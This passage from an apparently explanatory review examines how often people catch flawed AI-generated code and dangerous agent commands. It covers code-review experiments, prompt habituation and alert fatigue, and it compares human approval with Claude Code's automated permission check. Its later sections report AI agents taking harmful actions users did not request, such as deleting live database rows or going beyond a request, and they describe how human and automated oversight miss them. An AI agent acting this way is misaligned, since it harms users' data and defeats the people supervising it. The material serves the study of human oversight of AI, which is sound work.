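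This study compared interfaces directly, but it doesn't show that people review inline completions more carefully, because many developers in the completion group copied code from the web. When they pasted a complete piece of code, the tool never offered its flawed suggestion. The study is more useful as evidence about testing, since every program written with either AI tool, including the insecure ones, passed the researchers' functional tests.

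One developer in the completion group, who worked in cybersecurity, had already chosen a secure encryption mode when he ran the program and it failed for an unrelated reason. While trying to fix the error, he accepted the tool's suggestion of an insecure mode without questioning it. Running the code again would not reveal that the new mode was insecure.

Scientific programs can pose a similar difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues note that scientists often write code to explore data or simulate something they can't observe directly, so they don't know in advance what the right result is. If the code runs and produces a plausible number, the scientist may have no reason to look further. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 99% of respondents said they had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported this less often (a correlation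 of −0.53), but self-reported habits are weak evidence that careful reading was the cause.

Deferred checking is most dangerous when running the code itself does the damage. If the command that deletes the wrong customers appeared as an inline completion, someone who checks code by running it would discover the mistake only after deleting active customers' records.

A quick glance at the command before running it might not be enough either. The programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) often judged suggestions by looking for particular keywords or structures, and the faulty command has all the right ones. A safer test is to replace `DELETE` with `SELECT *`, which lists the customers the command would remove without deleting them.

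## How many errors do people catch when they read a diff or code from a chat?

A diff or a chat answer lets people read code before they use it. The clearest evidence of how many errors they catch comes from studies of ordinary code review, without any AI. Researchers wrote code changes with planted defects and asked developers to review them, presenting the changes much as programmers' usual review tools would. The results show how well people can find errors in a diff, but people may read an AI tool's changes more or less closely than a colleague's.

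Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers had planted one defect in each of two files without telling participants beforehand. One defect was in a discount rule. The documentation promised 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code checked for `membershipLevel > 2` instead of `>= 2`, so customers at level 2 got no discount. This resembles the wrong sign in the deletion command, except that here the correct rule was written a few lines above the mistake. The other defect was a missing `break` statement, which made the program add a second surcharge to deliveries to the UK. The researchers counted a defect as found only if the reviewer left a comment near it that clearly described it. Of the participants, 26 found both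 defects, 50 found one and 30 found neither.

Three similar experiments used other kinds of planted defect. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, gave each of 85 developers one of two short changes and told them to find as many bugs as possible. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports on 146 developers who reviewed a change containing one ordinary bug and one security flaw. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review a 160-line change with two planted security flaws. The table covers only reviewers who had no hint about which kind of defect to look for.

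| Experiment | Planted defect | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Spadini and colleagues | Wrong result in an unusual case (first change) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* | SQL injection: attackers can slip their own commands into a database query | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Spadini and colleagues | Crash on a missing value (second change) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
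| *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* | Wrong result in an unusual case | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Discount rule that leaves out level 2 | 52 of 106 (49%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing `break` statement | 50 of 106 (47%) |
| Spadini and colleagues | Wrong result in an unusual case (second change) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Braz and colleagues | Outdated method of protecting stored passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) |
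| *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* | A less familiar failure to check input | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Spadini and colleagues | Crash if other code passes in a missing value (first change) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Braz and colleagues | Password written to an error log | 1 of 33 (3%) |

Reviewers typically catch an ordinary mistake in a program's logic about half the time. The rate varies widely and depends heavily on whether they usually look for that kind of defect. Developers told Spadini and colleagues that they rarely check for missing values passed in from other code, because they assume that code has already checked for them.

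These rates probably overstate the share of errors people catch at work. All four teams excluded some people who submitted a review without leaving any comments, which removes participants who barely did the task. That makes sense in a study of how well people read, but some reviewers at work do approve a diff after a glance, and a more demanding interface would be aimed at them.

The experiments also have no false rejection rate, because their outcome measure was whether a reviewer found the planted defect. Criticising a lot of sound code would not have affected a reviewer's result. Reviewers did have to identify the actual defect, so vague suspicion didn't count.

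### Position and size

Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a defect is harder to find at the end of a diff. They showed about half of the participants the file with the discount rule first and the file with the missing `break` last, and reversed the order for the rest.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
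| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount rule is statistically significant, but the difference for the missing `break` is small enough to be chance. For the two defects combined, participants caught 57% in the first file and 40% in the last. The first file was on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of participants said afterwards that the file's position had not affected whether they found the defect.

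Both groups were given the same code and submitted their reviews in the same way, so the effort of accepting it was constant. Only the order of the files differed, and that changed how often people caught one of the errors.

The researchers report 64% lower odds of finding the discount error when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found the error divided by the number who didn't, so they fell from 34/22, or about 1.55, to 18/32, or about 0.56. The catch rate fell by about 41%. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, which is a different claim and omits that the effect was clear for only one of the two defects.

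GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically by default, so the deletion command in a file like `tasks/purge_customers.sql` would appear after everything in the `app` and `config` folders, even though it's the most dangerous line in the change. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that review tools could show the most problematic files first, or whoever wrote the change could tell reviewers where to start.

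Five files is a small change for a coding agent. Rahman and colleagues analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any particular file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. This compounds, so the odds of a file receiving a comment are about half as high in a ten-file pull request as in a two-file one. Some of the decline may be harmless, because large changes often include routine edits that need no comment. Reviewers may also have read a file carefully and left no comment because they found nothing wrong.

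Rahman and colleagues also tried to measure how many bugs got past the reviewers. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request that changed it fixed a bug in it. The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, about 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, while very large ones overload them.

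I would not put much weight on this pattern.

By this measure, 57% of the tracked files had a hidden bug, which is implausibly high. The measure counted any commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error" as a bug fix, even if the bug was in the file long before the review. Small pull requests may also be common in code that needs constant repair. The data do not show whether splitting a large change into smaller ones would lead reviewers to catch more errors.

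### Telling reviewers what to look for

The lowest catch rates in the first table come from reviewers who had no reason to think about security. Braz and colleagues tested the effect of giving reviewers a reason. They randomly assigned participants to four groups that all reviewed the same change. The first group had no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two had the same security instruction plus a checklist, with either 22 general questions or seven tailored to the change.

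| Group | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the instruction alone raised the catch rate from 12% to 54%. That is a little more than a fourfold increase. The researchers say detection became eight times more likely, but their figure is again a ratio of odds. The effect is still very large for a few sentences that added no work to submitting a review. Reviewers who missed the logged password without the instruction most often explained that they had been concentrating on something other than security.

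The checklists come close to a direct test of acceptance effort. Reviewers had to answer each question with yes, no or irrelevant, and the website warned them about any they had left open, so they had more to do before finishing than the group with only the instruction. Both lists also included questions that pointed to the planted flaws. Even so, reviewers caught 51% of the flaws with the long checklist and 57% with the short one, compared with 54% with the instruction alone. None of these differences is statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points, but it does rule out an improvement close to the size of the instruction's effect.

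An instruction can't help people recognise a flaw they don't know about. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, the researchers told participants who had missed the security flaw that the change contained a vulnerability, and invited them to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, compared with only seven of the 52 who had missed the less familiar flaw. About two thirds of the developers assigned to the less familiar flaw never found it, even after the warning. Nobody who looked again reported the ordinary bug for the first time, which suggests that the warning made people look for security problems but didn't make them more careful in general.

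A colleague's comment can be a more specific hint. Spadini and colleagues put two bugs of the same kind into each change and showed some reviewers a comment that pointed out the first. When the comment was about a missing value passed in from other code, 13 of 21 reviewers found the second bug, compared with 2 of 17 without the comment. In the other change, the comment was about an unusual case that the program handled wrongly. It made little difference there, with 10 of 22 reviewers finding the second bug with the comment and 8 of 25 without it.

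The researchers had expected the comments to distract people from other kinds of bug. They found no significant evidence of this, although the groups were too small to rule it out. In the first change, 67% of those who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 82% of those who didn't.

For the deletion command, a useful hint might be a note at the top of the diff saying that the change deletes customer records and that the reviewer should check which ones. This requires no extra click. The note might help less if it appeared on every change, but these experiments couldn't test that because each participant did only one review session.

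### Code from a chat

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* describes a study in which researchers planted bugs in the answers of a chat assistant that 917 students used in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. A student described a task in words, and the assistant wrote a program in C. The system ran the program against hidden tests before showing it to the student. If it failed, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the system asked the same AI model for five versions, each with a small, realistic mistake, and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. One of these injected bugs reversed the comparison in a sorting program from `>` to `<`, the same mistake as in the deletion command.

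The students learned at the start that the model was likely to make mistakes and that they should read its code carefully and correct it where necessary. The system did not label bugs as natural or injected. The table shows how the students responded to the first answer in a session when it contained a bug.

| Student's response | Injected bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
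| Wrote a new prompt first | 31% | 52% |
| Succeeded with that response | 90% | 51% |
| Median size of the edit, for those who edited | 4 characters | 24 characters |

When a student wrote a new prompt, the researchers counted it as a success if the assistant's next program would have passed the tests before the system added another bug. Natural bugs often arose because the student had described the task badly, so rewriting the prompt made sense. The system injected bugs only into correct programs, and students could usually fix these bugs by changing a few characters. The researchers therefore don't treat the gap between 90% and 51% as a fair comparison of how difficult the two kinds of bug were.

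The study measures how well people repair code once they know it's wrong, so the 90% isn't a catch rate. The students didn't have to notice the bug by reading, because they could run the program against the hidden tests and see a case that failed.

Faulty code was also far more common than in ordinary use. About 93% of the programs the assistant supplied were faulty, so a student who distrusted every one of them would nearly always have been right. The other 7% were correct programs that the system had failed to break. The researchers left these out of this analysis, so it doesn't measure how often students "repair" code that works.

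At work, people decide for themselves how closely to read. The 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* were mostly software developers in Bangladesh. A quarter said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. Between 10% and 13% of people with up to seven years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with at least half of those with eight years or more.

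People who said they read more carefully were less likely to say they accepted code because it looked right (a correlation of −0.68). Like the link between careful reading and fewer accepted bugs (−0.53), this correlation is between self-reports from the same people, and the researchers note that general conscientiousness could explain part of it. Accepted bugs are also hard to report accurately, because people can count only the ones they later discovered, and someone who rarely checks may discover fewer.

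The same researchers also watched 14 developers build a small application with AI tools, and partway through asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the important code themselves, or had deliberately read it, went straight to the right file. Three others couldn't find the right file. One of these three had noticed the agent going wrong and stopped it, but later couldn't find a minor bug in the program it produced. Two developers who had typed very little were just as quick as those who had written everything, because their teams' instructions made the AI tool organise code in a way they already knew. This suggests that familiar structure can reduce the effort of inspecting code, although 14 sessions are too few to say by how much.

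### Does having to copy the code make people read it?

Moving code out of a chat takes more work than pressing Tab, but people can still do it without much thought. In the experiment reported in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers first tried to solve a problem on their own and then received an AI-generated solution, which they could use in full, in part or not at all. The researchers required the first attempt because many participants in pilot tests had copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question. The pilot involved only five developers, so this is little more than an anecdote.

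In their experiment, Li and colleagues varied whether the AI's code came with explanatory comments. Programmers whose version had comments submitted code more similar to the AI's, regardless of their expertise. Comments can make code easier to check, but they might also make it look more trustworthy. The study measured how much of the solution people adopted, not whether they caught errors in it, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

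*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* compared whole snippets with inline completions, but it can't settle the question either, because many developers in the completion group never saw the flawed suggestion. None of these studies isolates the copy-and-paste step. Researchers could isolate it by showing everyone the same chat answers, some with a planted error, and giving one group a button that inserts the code while the other group has to select, copy and paste it. If copying makes people read the code, the second group should catch more of the errors without rejecting more of the correct answers.

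## Why do people stop reading confirmation prompts?

People often answer confirmation prompts without reading them, even though a prompt blocks the task until somebody answers and so should be harder to overlook than grey text at the cursor or one line in a long diff. Most of the research on why comes from outside AI, in studies of browser warnings, phone permissions, drug alerts and X-ray screening. It supports three explanations: people pay less attention to a prompt as it repeats, they demand more evidence before reporting a problem that is rare, and they learn that reading seldom changes anything.

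### Habituation

*Habituation* is when people pay less attention to a signal because it keeps recurring without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes how this is thought to work. A person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it. The brain compares later warnings with that model, and if they look alike, the person relies on the model and looks less closely. This doesn't require a conscious decision. After a break from the warnings, the model fades and some attention returns.

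In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that activity in visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, then fell further with later exposures. In a separate scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues saw a similar decline for pictures of ordinary software, though it was steeper for security warnings. They argue that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

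Vance and colleagues followed 15 people through five daily scans. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings among them were. Forty of the warnings appeared four times a day, 20 in the same form each time and 20 with a different variation each time, such as a red background or an animation. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Attention recovered slightly overnight and declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

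It is reasonable to look less at a picture you have already seen a dozen times, because it contains nothing new. A coding agent's permission prompt keeps the same frame, but the command inside it changes. Two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, come closer to this situation. In the first, from 2013, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% immediately noticed the change. In the second, from 2014, showing a dialog more often reduced the share of people who immediately noticed a change by about two-thirds.

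Vance and colleagues also measured behavior in a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, a prompt listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting. They saw an average of 4.7 prompts per weekday, and about 37% of the prompts included a forbidden permission, which served as a planted error.

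| Appearance of the prompt | Students | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Different each time | 47 | 87% | 76% |

The researchers randomly assigned students to see either fixed or changing prompts. Both groups had the same information and accepted in the same way, although some of the changing prompts were animated and may have caused a moment's delay. Each further prompt a student saw lowered the odds of refusing a forbidden app by about 2.7% with the fixed prompt and about 1.2% with the changing prompt.

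Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The analysis covers only apps with forbidden permissions, so it gives no false rejection rate and can't rule out that the students became more willing to accept any app. They had reason to, because refusing an app meant finding another one to review, and the apps were safe, so a student who ignored the instructions would have seen no harm. The rarity of bad prompts can't explain the decline, because students should have refused more than a third of the prompts.

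### Rare problems

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target that was present in either half of the images or 1% of them. They missed 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

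Experts also miss more targets in real work when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had clinicians read the same breast X-rays in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and during their ordinary screening work, where about 1% did. The clinicians missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory and 30% in the clinic, according to a summary of the experiment by Evans and colleagues. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but if anything the clinicians should have tried harder with what appeared to be real patients.

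When targets are rare, people seem to require more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) seems to change little. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the average may be too high.

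A higher criterion also reduces false rejections. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity ($d'$) of 2.1, like the careful reviewer in the earlier hypothetical example, and the catch rate falls from 93% to 70% only because the criterion rises. The false rejection rate then falls from about 27% to about 6%. As the threshold rule implies, this can be a good trade when bad items are rare and do little harm, but it is a poor one when a missed item could delete a company's active customers.

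Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account in which people also have a threshold for giving up the search, which is closer to what happens when someone stops reading a prompt. A readiness to repeat the usual response also influences the effect, and for a permission prompt that response would be pressing "Yes".

Some bad items are much rarer than the 1% in Wolfe's experiment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. The rarity of each kind of item seems to matter, so someone who regularly refuses one kind of bad command could still miss another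 kind that almost never comes up.

It is unclear how strongly the prevalence effect applies to permission prompts. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. People who approve an agent's commands seldom get such immediate feedback. In some experiments where people classified one item at a time without feedback, making targets rarer had the opposite effect and led people to count more items as targets. Approving a command is arguably more like classifying one item than searching a crowded image. But people may treat each approval that causes no visible trouble as confirmation that they were right to approve.

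Slowing people down does not reliably remove the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. The only one that helped people catch more rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also raised false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion.

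### When reading seldom pays

Hospital software offers the longest record of people dismissing prompts that are usually unhelpful. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may show an alert that the drug could interact with another medicine or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, or about 92%.

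Like a high acceptance rate, a high override rate doesn't show how many mistakes people made. In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians or pharmacists checked patients' records to judge whether an override was appropriate, for example because the patient had already tolerated the drug combination. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. An override also doesn't prove that the doctor ignored the alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert and then act on it, for instance by ordering a heart test.

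But some of the alerts warn of real danger. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. A doctor who has learned to dismiss every alert therefore saves time on most of them but occasionally harms a patient.

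The effects of repetition and low value are hard to separate, because a repeated prompt is often one the person has already dealt with. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. These clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies, a rate so low that it was hard to see what reduced it. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and these reminders gave clearer results.

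Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. But when Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, acceptance did not steadily decline in the months after launch, as we would expect if clinicians were simply becoming habituated. This suggests that whether a reminder contained new information mattered more than habituation.

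The evidence is inconclusive. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as how sick their patients were. The analysis did adjust for this. Six reminders are also a small sample. The same article cites an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation.

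People may dismiss even an accurate prompt if it appears at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one interviewee described dismissing alerts about a patient's resuscitation status because they appeared when the interviewee had opened the record for another purpose. Developers could dismiss a permission prompt for the same reason if it appears while they are debugging.

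### The cost of reading every prompt

A simple calculation shows how quickly reading stops paying when bad actions become rare. If reading a prompt takes $t$ seconds, a share $b$ of prompts are bad and the reader catches a share $c$ of the bad ones, then:

$$\text{Reading time per bad action caught} = \frac{t}{b \times c}$$

Suppose that reading and judging a command takes ten seconds and that the reader catches 80% of the bad ones. Both numbers are assumptions.

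| Bad prompts | Prompts read for each bad action caught | Reading time for each bad action caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 25 | About 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,250 | About 3.5 hours |

If 1 prompt in 20 is bad, reading them all is worthwhile when a bad action would take more than about four minutes to fix. If only 1 in 1,000 is bad, the fix would have to take more than about 3.5 hours. A command that creates a file in the wrong folder takes far less time than that to fix, and the command that deletes the active customers takes far more, but someone who stops reading altogether treats them the same way.

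Reading selectively would take less time. Suppose that only one prompt in ten contains a command that could do serious harm, and that all the bad prompts are in that group. A person who reads only that group would find one bad prompt for every 100 read. The time needed to find one would fall from 3.5 hours to about 21 minutes, plus the time spent deciding which prompts to read.

People rarely know how common bad actions are and have to judge from experience. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day, of which 1 in 1,000 asks about a bad action, will see no such prompts in about 78% of five-day weeks. After several of those weeks, they might naturally conclude that the prompts are useless. Bad actions they approved without noticing would strengthen that impression, because they look like good ones.

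### Why reflexive acceptance is not inevitable

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Malware warnings appear for sites that could infect a computer, and phishing warnings appear for sites that try to trick people, for example into giving away a password. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has reached the genuine site. The table shows how often people continued to the site anyway.

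| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six types of warning most of the time. In both browsers, they ignored certificate warnings most often. This fits the idea that people learn which prompts are worth heeding. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while a harmless but badly configured site could trigger a certificate warning.

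Users also behaved very differently in the two browsers when faced with the same kind of certificate problem. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, which may have deterred people. But users chose their own browser, and the browsers differed in other ways. Chrome completely blocked access to some important sites when their certificates failed, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two rates.

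Firefox also remembered when a user had chosen to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. A person who left one suspicious site and visited a second one nine times would have continued past 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same choices in both. Repeated warnings may also have led Chrome users to pay less attention to each one.

The number of clicks does not seem to explain why Chrome users continued past warnings more often than Firefox users. Continuing past a certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but malware and phishing warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, and Chrome users still continued more often. About 85% of people who reached the last step of Firefox's certificate warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that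 further clicks seldom change it. Their study was not designed to test this, and trials that deliberately add effort to confirmation provide better evidence.

Chrome users showed signs of both reading certificate warnings and dismissing them by reflex. The most common warnings, 56% of the total, were about certificates from an issuer that the browser didn't trust, and people continued past 81.8% of these. They continued past only 57.4% of the less common warnings about expired certificates. They also answered the more common warning faster. About half of the answers came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue. But people must also have taken in some of the text, because they responded differently to the two errors, which Chrome described in the main warning. In Firefox, which showed the error only in a later dialog,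 the type of error made little difference to whether people continued.

In Chrome, 47% of people who continued past a certificate warning decided within 1.5 seconds, hardly enough time to read a paragraph. Among those who left, 47% decided within 3.5 seconds. Some of them may also have left by reflex, so even when most people obey a warning, most may not have read it.

### What each mechanism predicts

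The three explanations lead to different expectations about permission prompts.

| Mechanism | As a session gets longer | As bad actions become rarer | If the prompt's wording or appearance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The catch rate falls with each similar prompt and partly recovers after a break | No direct effect, because what matters is how many similar prompts people see | A new appearance restores some attention, even with the same information |
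| Prevalence effect | The catch rate falls while people learn how rare bad actions are, then levels off | The catch rate and the false rejection rate both fall, while sensitivity stays about the same | Little effect, unless the new wording changes how common people think bad actions are |
| Learned low value | People read less as harmless prompts accumulate, and a break doesn't help | People stop reading once the expected saving is smaller than the cost, and they stop sooner where the possible harm is minor | Wording helps if it makes prompts quicker to judge or reliably marks the risky ones, but a new appearance alone has no lasting effect |

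All three explanations are compatible with a catch rate that falls during a session with a coding agent. How people respond to the first few prompts the next morning would be more informative, because only habituation predicts that they will read more carefully after a night's rest if they have learned nothing new about the risk.

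## How often do people stop a harmful action when an agent asks permission?

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse permission prompts that they should refuse. Anthropic found that paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their request. Neither experiment isolates the effect of acceptance effort, because Anthropic studied only one kind of prompt and compared people with an automated check, while the three permission designs that Yan compared also differed in other ways.

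### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code. They worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

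Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The sample is large enough that the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the main doubts are about the study's setting.

The catch rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Habituation could explain the decline, but so could testers learning that the prompts were nearly always harmless.

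Whatever caused it, the decline explains only a small part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests in their own work, or they may have had little reason to refuse.

The testers had good reason to approve commands in the test environment, since wiping a disposable machine does the user no harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners about permission prompts, in which 82.2% of the 107 who answered these questions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might have looked harder at a command that threatened their own company's customer records. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the experiment could also overstate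 how many dangerous commands they stop at work.

Anthropic's article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which makes the 143 refusals hard to interpret. If they also refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts, their sensitivity ($d'$) was zero and they were guessing, but if they refused 3%, it was about 0.8. The article also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic published the experiment to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

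The article also reports on real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. An AI model rated the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users mostly chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them in March not to substitute automatic review for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group.

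### The automated check

The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six commands the check allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
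|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a review by these testers after the check would have stopped only six more commands. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The most likely reason is that the commands the check missed also tended to look less dangerous to people.

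The 89% applies to commands whose danger is clear from the text. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the check on actions that were wrong only because they didn't match what the user meant. The tasks came from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode that used deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of support tickets but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files.

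On these tasks, Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went too far (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 that were fine (37%). That is little better than guessing, and far from the 0.4% of ordinary actions that it wrongly blocked in Anthropic's March tests. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits and submitted the same actions again. The share of bad actions that the check approved fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of good ones it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from the first run because the check does not always give the same answer twice.)

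A person who makes a vague request usually knows whose files they meant, but a check can't use that information unless they state it. People in Anthropic's experiment couldn't draw on such knowledge because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything they intended. If the company asks to delete customers who have been inactive for two years, a check can compare the wrong sign with that request. If the user had typed just "clean up the customer table", only the user would know which customers to delete.

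### Three ways to supervise an assistant

Yan's participants supervised a simulated personal assistant instead of a coding agent. Yan recruited US residents through a testing service on August 4 and 5, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and paid each person $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 people remained.

The assistant worked through a scripted day of 18 actions. Its goals were to sort the inbox and calendar, get the user to the airport and wrap up the travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for those goals. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond them and served as planted errors. Everyone read the same plain-language descriptions, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", and saw the tool's technical name only if they opened a small information window. No real money or messages were involved.

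| Design | People | Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | The user allows or denies all 18 actions | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
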